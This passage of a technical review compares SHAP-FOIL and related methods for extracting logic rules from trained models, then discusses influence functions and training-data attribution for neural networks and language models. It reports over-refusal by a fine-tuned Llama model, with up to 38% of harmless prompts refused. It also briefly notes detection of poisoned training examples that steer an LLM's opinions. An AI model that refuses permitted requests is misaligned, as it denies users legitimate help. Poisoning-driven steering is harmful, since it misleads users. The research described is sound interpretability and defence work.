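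Shakerin and Gupta's counts show a smaller advantage for SHAP-FOIL than they claim when they also write that it produces an order of magnitude fewer rules in many cases. The largest ratio is on breast cancer, where ALEPH's program has 20 lines and SHAP-FOIL's has 5. On ionosphere, SHAP-FOIL's program is one line longer than ALEPH's. Over all nine data sets, SHAP-FOIL needed 77 lines, about 40% fewer than ALEPH's 127. The heart-disease count is uncertain, because the paper lists 15 clauses for ALEPH in the text but 13 lines in the table.

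SHAP-FOIL's program is shorter than ALEPH's partly because its clauses can use negation. ALEPH's clauses had no negation, so a program for "at least one coloured vessel" would need separate clauses for one, two and three vessels. Three of SHAP-FOIL's clauses cover all of these cases with `not major_vessels(X,0)`. Splitting each of them into three would give a program of 12 clauses, almost as long as ALEPH's.

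The methods also differ in how they treat numerical features. Wang and Gupta (2021) note in *FOLD-R++* that ALEPH can't handle them, so someone has to divide them into ranges first. SHAP-FOIL's better accuracy could therefore come from the SVM, the Shapley values or just its more flexible intervals.

### SHAP-FOLD, which uses every example

Shakerin and Gupta published SHAP-FOLD a year before SHAP-FOIL. It takes the Shapley values at every training example, without looking for influential points, and searches for feature values that are important together in many examples.

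The search uses high-utility itemset mining, a technique for finding the products that earn a shop the most when customers buy them together. In SHAP-FOLD, each example is a shopping basket, each feature value is a product, and its Shapley value is the profit. The utility of a set X of feature values is

$$u(X)=\sum_{T\,\supseteq\,X}\ \sum_{i\in X}u(i,T)$$

where T ranges over the examples that contain everything in X, and u(i, T) is the Shapley value of feature value i in example T. Here are three invented patients with heart disease:

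| Patient | Thallium result 7 | Type 4 chest pain | Exercise angina | Coloured vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 3 | – | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |

Type 4 chest pain alone has a utility of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. Thallium result 7 and type 4 chest pain occur together in patients 1 and 2, so their combined utility is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Adding exercise angina leaves only patient 1, and the utility drops to 0.8. No other set has a utility above 1.2, so the clause requires thallium result 7 and type 4 chest pain.

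If this clause also covers too many healthy patients, SHAP-FOLD swaps the classes and looks for what those healthy patients have in common. Suppose most of them have a high maximum heart rate. The result is a rule with an exception:

```
heart_disease(X) :- thallium_test(X,7), chest_pain(X,4),
                    not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- maximum_heart_rate(X,high).
```

The name `ab0` stands for "abnormal". Exceptions can have exceptions of their own, because SHAP-FOLD learns them with the same procedure. On a data set of 1,728 cars, SHAP-FOLD's first rule accepts a car with high safety unless the car seats only two people or costs a lot to maintain.

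Maximizing utility can also add conditions that hardly matter. If patients 1 and 2 both had normal blood sugar, with a Shapley value of 0.01 each, adding that condition would raise the utility from 1.20 to 1.22, so the clause would require normal blood sugar. SHAP-FOIL has the opposite weakness, since it can stop before it reaches an important feature.

SHAP-FOLD also needs numerical features to be grouped into ranges, because the mining step looks for identical values. Shakerin and Gupta attribute this restriction to SHAP, but SHAP-FOIL uses SHAP and doesn't have the restriction.

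Experiments compared SHAP-FOLD with ALEPH on nine data sets, using XGBoost models, for which software can compute Shapley values exactly and quickly. SHAP-FOLD was more accurate on five data sets and equally accurate on the other four. It took between 1 and 8 seconds, compared with 5 to 836 seconds for ALEPH, though it isn't clear whether SHAP-FOLD's times include training XGBoost and computing the Shapley values. On a set of chess endgames, SHAP-FOLD produced three clauses and ALEPH produced 283, both with an accuracy of 0.95.

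Six data sets clearly appear in the tests of both SHAP-FOIL and SHAP-FOLD. SHAP-FOIL was more accurate on kidney disease (0.97 against 0.93), ionosphere (0.90 against 0.85) and heart disease (0.90 against 0.81). SHAP-FOLD was more accurate on voting (0.95 against 0.91) and, by one point, on autism. They tied on breast cancer. These results can't settle whether support vectors are better starting points than all the examples together, because SHAP-FOIL explains SVMs while SHAP-FOLD explains XGBoost models, and only SHAP-FOLD learns exceptions. The SHAP-FOLD paper also doesn't report the accuracy of the XGBoost models themselves.

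### LIME-FOLD, which filters the features first

Attributions can also narrow the search without determining which literal is added next. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2019) does this with LIME-FOLD. For each example, LIME lists the features that contributed most to an XGBoost model's prediction, and LIME-FOLD deletes the others from that example's record. For one heart patient, this leaves three of the 13 features. FOLD, a version of FOIL that learns exceptions, then builds rules from the remaining features using information gain, so it can no longer pick irrelevant features by chance when few examples are left.

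Unlike SHAP-FOIL, LIME-FOLD also labels every example with the model's prediction, so it learns rules that are meant to match the model. This makes its scores hard to interpret. Shakerin and Gupta describe converting each data set and then cross-validating on the converted data. If the test cases kept their new labels, the reported accuracy measures how often the rules agree with XGBoost.

The paper includes a useful control, which is to run ALEPH on the same filtered data. The missing combination, FOLD without LIME, appears in Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2021), in *A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories*. Averaging over the nine data sets that both papers use gives:

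| Rule learner | Accuracy without LIME | Accuracy with LIME | F1 without LIME | F1 with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEPH | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| FOLD | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

LIME seems to help a little with ALEPH and more with FOLD. But about half of FOLD's gain in F1 comes from one data set, ecoli, and the two FOLD columns come from different papers. The change in labels could also explain some of the improvement, since a model's predictions may follow simpler patterns than real diagnoses. The table is only weak evidence that attributions lead to better rules.

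ALEPH's scores are the same to two decimals in the papers on LIME-FOLD, SHAP-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL, yet its running time on heart disease is 277 seconds in the LIME-FOLD paper and 28 seconds in the SHAP-FOLD paper. The scores match even on the credit data, for which the LIME-FOLD paper lists 125 applicants and the SHAP-FOLD paper lists 690. At least one of those two credit rows probably has the wrong label or the wrong scores.

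Readable rules can still mislead if readers don't know how the data encode a feature. In the LIME-FOLD paper, Shakerin and Gupta explain that more coloured vessels mean less narrowing. In the SHAP-FOIL paper, they read "at least one coloured vessel" as a sign of blockage. If the second reading is correct, a doctor who relied on the first would draw the wrong conclusion from three of SHAP-FOIL's six clauses.

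### Learning rules without a model

Wang, Shakerin and Gupta's Kmeans-FOLD divides the positive examples into clusters and runs FOLD on each cluster together with all the negative examples. Positive examples outside the cluster still count when FOLD chooses a literal, but with a lower weight. Like SHAP-FOIL, the method is meant to stop greedy search from cutting across natural groups, but it finds the groups in the data, without an SVM or any other model.

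Wang and colleagues justify the change by pointing out that clustering is fast, whereas computing Shapley values and mining itemsets are both NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This is a weak objection to SHAP-FOLD as Shakerin and Gupta used it, because the algorithm finished within 8 seconds on every data set. The objection is stronger for SHAP-FOIL, because there is no comparable shortcut for computing the Shapley values of an SVM with a general kernel.

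Clustering raised the average accuracy of FOLD-R, a version of FOLD for numerical features, from 0.89 to 0.95. However, Wang and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 1 to 10, ran each twice and reported the rule set with the best F1. If they chose it by its test score, the reported accuracy is too high. Picking the best of 20 independent scores with a standard deviation of two points would add nearly four points on average, even if clustering did nothing.

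FOLD-R++, by Wang and Gupta, is simpler still. It learns rules with exceptions directly from the labelled data, without a model or clusters. It is fast because it sorts each feature's values once and keeps running totals of positives and negatives, from which it computes the information gain of every possible cutoff. It stops adding conditions once few enough negatives remain, a threshold set by a ratio the user chooses. On a census data set of 32,561 people, setting this ratio to 0.5 cut the number of rules from hundreds to 13 and the time from about ten minutes to ten seconds.

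The accuracies of four of the methods on their shared data sets are:

| Data set | SHAP-FOIL (SVM) | SHAP-FOLD (XGBoost) | LIME-FOLD (XGBoost) | FOLD-R++ (no model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| kidney disease | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| voting | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| autism | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ionosphere | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
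| heart disease | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

SHAP-FOIL has the highest average, 0.93, but only because of the heart disease data set. Without that data set, FOLD-R++ averages 0.95 and SHAP-FOIL 0.93, so someone who only wants accurate rules has little reason to train an SVM first. SHAP-FOIL's programs are shorter on most of these data sets. Its program for autism has 6 lines, compared with an average of 24 rules for FOLD-R++, and its program for voting has 5, compared with 10 or 11.

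SHAP-FOIL's heart-disease score of 0.90 is well above the others. In the same papers, ALEPH, SHAP-FOLD, LIME-FOLD, FOLD-R++, XGBoost and the SVM itself all score between 0.78 and 0.82, and the best of Wang and colleagues' clustered runs reached 0.85. With about 300 patients, chance moves a score of 0.80 by roughly two points, so a ten-point lead is unlikely to be luck. SHAP-FOIL may have found better rules, or its rules may have been scored on training cases, which would also explain the gap.

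An independent test of FOLD-R++ shows how much such scores depend on the setup. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) ran it on ten random splits of five medical data sets in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*. Its accuracy was close to Wang and Gupta's on breast cancer, autism and ecoli, but lower on heart disease, at 74%. On kidney disease its accuracy was 62%, compared with 99% in the original paper. Its F1 there was 76%, about what a program would score by labelling every patient ill if 62% of patients were ill. The kidney disease result looks more like a problem with the setup than with the algorithm.

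Wielinga and Heyninck also found that the rules changed from one split to another. One of their FOLD-R++ programs for heart disease classifies a patient as healthy if the thallium result is 3 (normal) and the maximum heart rate is above 71, unless an exception applies. One exception is type 4 chest pain together with at least one coloured vessel. The thallium result, chest pain and coloured vessels are also prominent in SHAP-FOIL's program. FOLD-R++ selected them without using an SVM, so their presence in SHAP-FOIL's clauses is weak evidence about how the SVM works.

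### Shapley values for finished rules

Shapley values can also help decide which rules to keep after they have been extracted. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained neural networks on two medical data sets, fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions and turned the branches into rules. To choose among the rules, they computed a Shapley value for each rule instead of each feature.

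Shapley values handle overlapping rules better than deleting one rule at a time. Suppose two rules cover the same ten patients. Deleting either one leaves all ten covered, so both rules look useless, but deleting both leaves the ten uncovered. If the value of a rule set is the number of patients it covers, whichever rule is added first adds ten and the other adds none. Averaged over the two orders, each rule gets a Shapley value of 5.

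| Data set | Rules before and after | Accuracy of all rules | Accuracy of selected rules | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 14 → 4 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| diabetes | 31 → 8 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Removing most of the rules slightly improved the accuracy, so many of them were redundant or harmful. Alsowail and colleagues had also tried deleting rules one, two or three at a time. Their best result from this on breast cancer was also 0.92, but with 11 rules.

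A large Shapley value means that a rule strongly affects the output, not that it is right, so a bad rule that applies to many patients could also rank high. The results for the selected rules don't include fidelity scores, so it is unknown whether the four breast-cancer rules still describe the network.

The same idea would suit SHAP-FOIL. Six clauses have only 64 subsets, so their Shapley values could be computed exactly. If each subset were scored by how often it agrees with the SVM on new patients, a clause's Shapley value would measure the fidelity it adds, and a clause with a negative value would be a candidate for removal.

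### Do the influential points help?

SHAP-FOIL's distinctive idea is to start each clause from a support vector, but none of these comparisons tests that idea on its own. Replacing ALEPH with SHAP-FOIL changes the starting points, but also the order of the features, the intervals and the use of negation. In Sovrano's test with planted rules, SHAP values helped an extractor recover the exact rule, which is evidence that attributions help but doesn't show whether starting from influential points does.

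Support vectors may not be the best starting points, because many are borderline or badly fitted cases and a yes/no literal copies the starting patient's own value. Suppose a group has 20 diseased patients, of whom 16 have type 4 chest pain. Starting from a typical patient with type 4 pain gives the literal `chest_pain(X,4)`, which keeps 16 of them, while starting from a borderline patient without it gives `not chest_pain(X,4)`, which keeps only four. But support vectors lie where the SVM has to separate the classes, so the Shapley values there may better reflect which features decide close cases.

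Cluster centres are an alternative to influential training points. In *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025) cluster each class, assign every training point to its nearest pair of centres (one from each class), and train a small decision tree for each pair. On six data sets, these trees had three to six levels and came within about 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of single trees with nine or ten levels.

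The explanation of any one case is therefore much shorter, but the whole rule set may not be. Blachnik and colleagues report an average of 7 to 27 leaves per small tree, but their method uses 6 to 33 such trees. On their electricity data, 25 trees with about 26 leaves each make roughly 655 rules, more than the 550 from the single large tree. Their method also learns from the labels, so it shows that clusters can organize a rule search but not that they would help explain an SVM.

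A direct test would keep the SVM, the background data, the clause builder and Θ the same, and change only the starting points. If the SVM has 40 correctly classified positive support vectors, the versions could be:

| Starting points | Similarity measure | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| the 40 support vectors | weight × kernel value | the published method |
| the same 40 support vectors | kernel value only | whether the weights help |
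| 40 random positive cases | kernel value only | whether support vectors beat ordinary cases |
| the 40 positive cases nearest to cluster centres | kernel value only | whether typical cases work better |

The random and typical cases should also be ones that the SVM classifies correctly. The last three versions leave out the weights because most ordinary training points have a weight of zero, which would make their similarity to every case zero. The kernel should be RBF, since a polynomial kernel can rate a distant case as more similar than an identical one. Using real patients near the cluster centres avoids starting from an average with impossible values, such as 0.7 for male sex.

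All versions need the same number of starting points, because each point is another chance to produce a clause. The random version should run perhaps 100 times with different draws. If the rules from support vectors had a fidelity on new cases in the middle of those 100 results, starting from support vectors would have no visible benefit. If their fidelity were higher than nearly all of the results, that would be the first direct evidence for SHAP-FOIL's central idea. The comparison should also record accuracy and the number of clauses, since support vectors could improve one measure and worsen another.

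Repeating each version with the features in random order would test the Shapley values in the same way. The label test rejects impure clauses regardless of feature order, so even a random order might produce fairly accurate rules. The order should affect fidelity more than accuracy, especially if the clause builder tests clauses against the SVM's predictions.

The experiment also needs data sets on which support vectors are a small minority. On noisy data, most of an SVM's training points may become support vectors. If 80% of the eligible positive cases are support vectors, about 32 of 40 random cases will be too, and the versions will hardly differ.

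## Can the approach be used on neural networks and language models?

Two of SHAP-FOIL's three steps work on a neural network with little change. Software can estimate Shapley values by querying any model, and building a clause requires only the cases' feature values and labels. Finding the influential training points is harder. An SVM keeps its support vectors and adds up their terms to make a prediction, whereas a neural network's output has no separate term for any training example because the network keeps only its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers therefore have to estimate each example's influence, mostly with influence functions or gradient similarity.

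Language models add another problem, because a text has no ready-made columns such as age or blood pressure for a rule to mention.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the model's loss on one example, a measure of how wrong the model is there, would change if another example counted slightly more in training. For a training example z and a test example z′, Koh and Liang define it as

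$$\mathcal I(z,z')=-\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient ∇L(z), which gives how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter in θ. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how strongly the training set as a whole resists a change in the parameters. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) gives the direction and rate at which the parameters would move if z gained weight. Multiplying it by the gradient at z′ converts that movement into a change in the loss on z′. A negative result means z helps the model with z′, and a positive one means it hurts.

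Deleting z from n training examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in the loss is −𝓘(z, z′)/n. For example, a model might predict a single parameter, θ, for every input, with loss ½(θ − y)². Training it on the values 0, 0 and 3 sets θ to their mean, 1. Here H is 1 and the gradient at the value 3 is 1 − 3 = −2, so the estimated effect of deleting the 3 is to lower θ by 2/3. Retraining without it lowers θ by 1. In this model, the estimated change in θ is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 67% for three values and 99.7% for 303.

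The estimated change also grows with a value's distance from the mean, so it is largest for outliers. Koh and Liang show a similar effect in logistic regression, where examples with high training loss have more influence. SVMs also give their largest weights to the points they fit worst. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) found that influence functions often picked outlier training images, which they say tend to rank near the top for many different test images. In SHAP-FOIL, an outlier like this could attract the most cases and supply the first clause.

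For a neural network, this estimated effect of deletion has to stand in for SHAP-FOIL's similarity score.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of a neural network. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that such fixes move the estimate away from the deletion effect. H is also very large, with a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so every practical method approximates it.

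### Gradient similarity

The simplest approximation leaves H out and compares only the directions of the two gradients:

$$\text{cos}(z,z')=\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z')}{\|\nabla_\theta L(z)\|\;\|\nabla_\theta L(z')\|}$$

If the value is positive, one small training step on z would also lower the loss on z′, and if it is negative, the step would raise it. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients stops high-loss examples from dominating, which is one reason Bacha and George preferred this score. It also takes little compute, and its results are sometimes close to those of methods that take more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cites a comparison on BERT, an earlier language model, in which certain gradient-based methods correlated highly with ones that use the Hessian.

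But leaving out H can cause systematic mistakes. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help, although many did harm. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is never negative either.

### How reliable are the estimates?

An early test on language models was encouraging. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, trained BERT on two separate tasks: classifying the sentiment of sentences and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference). For each test case, they deleted the 10% of training examples that most supported the prediction and retrained. The model's confidence fell by 6.0% on sentiment and 11.6% on inference.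 Deleting a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% on sentiment and hardly changed it on inference. This shows that the top 1,000 of 10,000 examples matter as a group, but SHAP-FOIL requires the single point that matters most to each case.

Later tests were less favourable. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews work that found discrepancies between influence estimates and the results of actual retraining, and attributes them to the shape of the loss, the random starting parameters and the course of training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) measured the size of the discrepancies by repeatedly dropping a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the actual loss on a test example with the predicted loss. For an image classifier, the rank correlation for existing methods was only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion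 parameters, those methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC, the paper's own method, reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 on the same two tasks. It differentiates through every step of the training run instead of approximating H at the end. It also keeps the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out with different training data, which is necessary for explaining a trained model. However, each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data's weights, and many standard procedures don't.

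*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the randomness of training instead of holding it fixed, and needs only one training run. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reliably detected poisoned examples that steered the opinions in the model's output.

A score can also correctly predict an example's effect without showing which property of the example is responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". Comparing the two models let them check that the full model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether three approximations of influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On average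 the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the property.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that gradient similarity mostly measures the format of an answer rather than its content. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON, a structured data format. Different benchmarks in the same type of format had a similarity of about 0.4, after correction for noise. The same benchmark in two different types of format had a similarity of about 0. They also examined LESS, which selects training data by gradient similarity. When the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS picked examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would suggest.

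The format of an answer affects how a language model learns from it, so scores that reflect format aren't wrong. But a rule learner that grouped examples by gradient similarity could put arithmetic and history questions together because both have letter answers. If the available features described only the topic, no short clause would fit such a group.

### Two questions about a training point

SHAP-FOIL explains which features of an influential training point lead the model to classify that point as it does. This is a different question from which features make the point affect another prediction.

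In a linear SVM, the features that matter most to the prediction at a support vector can differ from those through which the support vector affects another prediction. In one example, the weights are (2, 1), the background for the Shapley values is zero, (1, 1) is a support vector, and the other prediction is for the point (0, 3). Each feature's Shapley value at the support vector is its weight times its value, so the first feature gets 2 and the second gets 1. The support vector affects the other prediction through the kernel, here the dot product of the two points, and only the second feature contributes to it.

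| Question | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the SVM give (1, 1) its output? | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Which features of (1, 1) affect the output at (0, 3)? | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The support vector's α and label multiply both numbers in the second row by the same factor, so they don't change the split. Feature 1 contributes the most to the SVM's output at (1, 1) but nothing to the support vector's effect on (0, 3).

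Suppose (0, 3) is a training case that SHAP-FOIL assigns to this support vector. The assignment depends entirely on feature 2, but SHAP-FOIL starts the clause with feature 1. If feature 1 is a yes/no feature, the first literal requires a "yes" and excludes the case. Shakerin and Gupta assume that the explanation at a support vector also holds for the points most similar to it. That assumption fails here, even though the model is linear and the attributions are exact.

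The second question avoids this mismatch, but its answer differs for each test point. To order the literals of a clause, a rule learner would have to average the answers over all the cases assigned to the training point. The average would describe how the training point influences its group, and a feature could rank high even if the model gives it a small weight.

Evidence from Han and colleagues suggests that the assumption holds better for some text tasks than for others. They identified the word that most supported each of BERT's predictions and checked whether training examples containing that word had more influence on the prediction. In sentiment analysis they did, but in natural language inference they tended to have less. Sentiment often depends on single words such as "awful", while inference depends on how the words of two sentences relate. Explanations are therefore less likely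 to carry over from a training example to its neighbours in tasks like inference.

### Training feature attribution

Bacha and George answer the second question for images, with a method they call training feature attribution. It finds the training images whose gradients are most similar to the test image's, then measures how sensitive that similarity is to each pixel of the training image to map the regions that matter. Because single maps are noisy, it averages them over about 50 copies of the image with random noise added.

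The maps depend on the test image. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. The Shapley values at that photograph for a given output would be the same for both test images.

Koh and Liang had already derived the corresponding formula for influence functions by differentiating the influence with respect to the training input. They mention that it can identify the features of a training point most responsible for a prediction, although Bacha and George write that nobody recognized its value for explanation at the time.

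To show that the question has a sensible answer, Bacha and George work through ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. All the training points but one have x₂ = 0, so only the last point, (0, c), carries information about x₂. For a test point (0, t), the prediction is

$$f(0,t)=\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2+\lambda}$$

With c = 2, t = 3 and λ = 1, this is 2.4. The exact calculation correctly assigns all of it to x₂ at the training point (0, 2), and zero to every other training point and feature.

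This supports the idea but not the method used on images. The predictions of ridge regression, like those of an SVM, can be written as an exact sum over the training points, but a neural network's can't. Measuring the sensitivity of the gradient similarity would fail on this example. The gradients at (0, 2) and (0, 3) point in the same direction, so their similarity is at its maximum of 1, where a small change in either feature has no first-order effect. Both features would therefore score zero. Averaging over slightly noisy copies would restore a little credit for x₂.

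The main test on real images used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Bacha and George took 50 test images and, for each, the 20 most helpful images from a set they had held back from training. They kept only the highlighted pixels of a held-back image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. Keeping the highlighted 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The difference shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer clear at 70%.

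They call this retraining, but it is a single extra step on images the network had never learned from. It shows that the highlighted pixels would be useful for further training. Testing whether those pixels shaped the existing prediction would require masking them in the original training set and training again from the start.

One of their examples shows why it can help to look at training points. They added a red square to every training image of a sheep, and the network learned to recognize sheep by the square. It often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard attribution map of a misclassified test image highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight, but the map of the most influential training image highlighted the square. Asking SHAP-FOIL's question would probably have revealed the square too, because the square also explains why the network classifies that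 training image as a sheep.

### Tracing a language model's refusals to training examples

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, study refusal of requests in the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They work in the opposite order to SHAP-FOIL, first building a readable model of this behaviour and then asking how each training example would change it.

The features of the readable model come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often describe what such a feature responds to, for example "violent scene requests". Habibi and colleagues kept the 75 of 12,288 features that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict the log-probability that the response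 begins with "I can't":

$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

X holds the 75 features for each prompt, Y the log-probabilities, and W one weight per feature.

Next, they took 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful requests with a refusal and half harmless requests with a helpful answer. For each one, they simulated a single training step and calculated the resulting change in W. The step can change W by altering which features a prompt activates (X) or how likely the model is to refuse (Y). For instance, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog moved the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as hoped, but it also moved unrelated features for requests about religious and ethnic groups.

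These results describe the language model only as far as the linear model does. Habibi and colleagues turned its output into a yes/no prediction and compared it with whether the language model had actually refused:

| Test prompts | Linear model | Always predicting the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| harmful, with refusals and answers balanced | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

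Habibi and colleagues call these figures test accuracy, but they measure fidelity, because the reference is the language model's own behaviour. On the mixed prompts, the linear model hardly improves on a constant guess. In five of six experiments, its largest weight in favour of refusal belonged to a feature for general informational requests, although in the raw data that feature goes with slightly fewer refusals. A rule based on this weight would therefore get the direction wrong. Habibi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the regression's penalty, which causes the feature to be used to offset others.

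They also used the method to clean the training data. They fine-tuned the language model either on all 200 examples or on only those left after removing the ones that mainly affected unintended features. Another language model then judged its responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
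|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0% | 74% | 4% |
| all 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 38% |
| after automatic removal | 80.0% | 96% | 36% |
| after removal with human review | 84.0% | 96% | 28% |

The reported gain of 4.5 points, from the second row to the fourth, is nine responses out of 200. It depended on people reviewing the flagged examples, as automatic removal gained only half a point. The model with no fine-tuning was still the most accurate, although it answered far more of the harmful prompts. Each condition was run only once, and none removed the same number of examples at random, which might also have reduced the excessive refusals, since a smaller training set changes the model less.

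### Recovering rules from a language model's behaviour

Sovrano's RuleSHAP derives if-then rules for language models from attributions, but it doesn't use training points. To create features for the rules, he has the language model score thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or controversial each topic is. He then asks it to explain each topic and scores the explanations on qualities such as length and readability. This turns text into a table that an ordinary rule learner can use.

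The 14 planted rules, or triggers, came from instructions given to the model along with the request. In one of them, topics with a commonness of at most 2 and a positivity of at least 3 got long explanations. RuleSHAP builds on RuleFit, which grows many small decision trees, turns their branches into rules and keeps those that predict the output best. RuleSHAP makes the trees more likely to use features with large Shapley values. It also makes rules with such features easier to keep, by solving

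$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac12\|v-Xw\|^2+\alpha\sum_j\frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j+\varepsilon}$$

Here v is the output score, X records which rules apply to which topics, w_j is the weight of rule j, and ρ_j is the average importance of the features in that rule. The constant α sets the overall penalty, and ε prevents division by zero. As in a Lasso, the penalty removes many rules, and it is lighter for rules about important features.

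The background for the Shapley values is a topic that scores just below the minimum on every property, which could have hidden some triggers. Suppose the output is 1 for a long explanation and 0 for a short one, and only uncommon, positive topics get long ones. For an uncommon, positive topic, positivity gets a Shapley value of 1 and commonness gets 0, because the topic matches the background on commonness. For a common, positive topic, positivity gets 0.5 and commonness gets −0.5. Sovrano combines the absolute values over all topics, so commonness still counts as important. With this background, a method that looked only at cases where the behaviour occurs, as SHAP-FOIL looks only at positive support vectors, would miss commonness.

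RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit in exactly matching the planted rules, 0.571 to 0.314 on average, depended on the type of trigger:

| Type of trigger | Number of triggers | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| one condition | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| several conditions that must all hold | 5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| conditions with gaps | 6 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

RuleSHAP did no worse on triggers with several conditions than on those with one, but it performed poorly on triggers whose values had gaps between them. These triggers made explanations harder to read if a topic's interdisciplinarity score was 1, 3 or 5, but not if it was 2 or 4. A single interval can't include 1, 3 and 5 without also including 2 and 4. SHAP-FOIL also uses intervals, so it would need a separate clause for each of the three values.

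Most of the failures had only one wrong condition or cutoff. But RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per language model, so the right rule is easy to find only if it ranks near the top. The method also found regularities that nobody had planted. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, explanations of common topics were easier to read, and on new topics the effects of such rules had the expected direction 97% of the time.

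### Joining the three ingredients

SHAP-FOIL combines influential training points, feature attributions and rules. The methods for larger models each lack at least one of them:

| Method | Influential training points | Feature attribution | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-FOIL | support vectors | Shapley values | yes |
| Training feature attribution | images with similar gradients | pixels of the training image | no |
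| Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution | fine-tuning examples | weights on internal features | no |
| RuleSHAP | no | Shapley values | yes |

None of these works on neural networks and language models combines rule extraction, Shapley attributions and influential training points, although a dedicated search might find one that does. This may be partly because the methods come from separate fields. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on features and research on training data developed mostly separately while using the same techniques. For example, Data Shapley applies the Shapley formula to training examples instead of features to measure each example's value.

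A combination looks feasible for a small network trained on tabular data. With 303 patients, one could retrain the network 303 times, leaving out a different patient each time, and record how the predictions for the other patients change. That would take less computation than MAGIC, which would need the equivalent of roughly 900 to 1,500 training runs to cover all the patients.

Choosing the starting points would take more thought with a neural network. In an SVM, most training points often have a weight of exactly zero, which keeps the list short. In a neural network, nearly every training example has some influence, so the user would have to set a cutoff. Gradient similarity would also cause a problem, because every example has a similarity of 1 with itself. If all 303 patients were candidates, each would normally be assigned to itself, and every interval would shrink to a single value.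 Choosing perhaps 40 candidates first would avoid this.

Comparing every training example with every other is infeasible for a language model. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with samples of five million sentences, which would already make about 12.5 trillion pairs. A rule learner would have to start from a few hundred examples of the behaviour in question. Scores like Sovrano's could supply the features, and the answer format could be added as another column so that a clause could include it when the examples have it in common.

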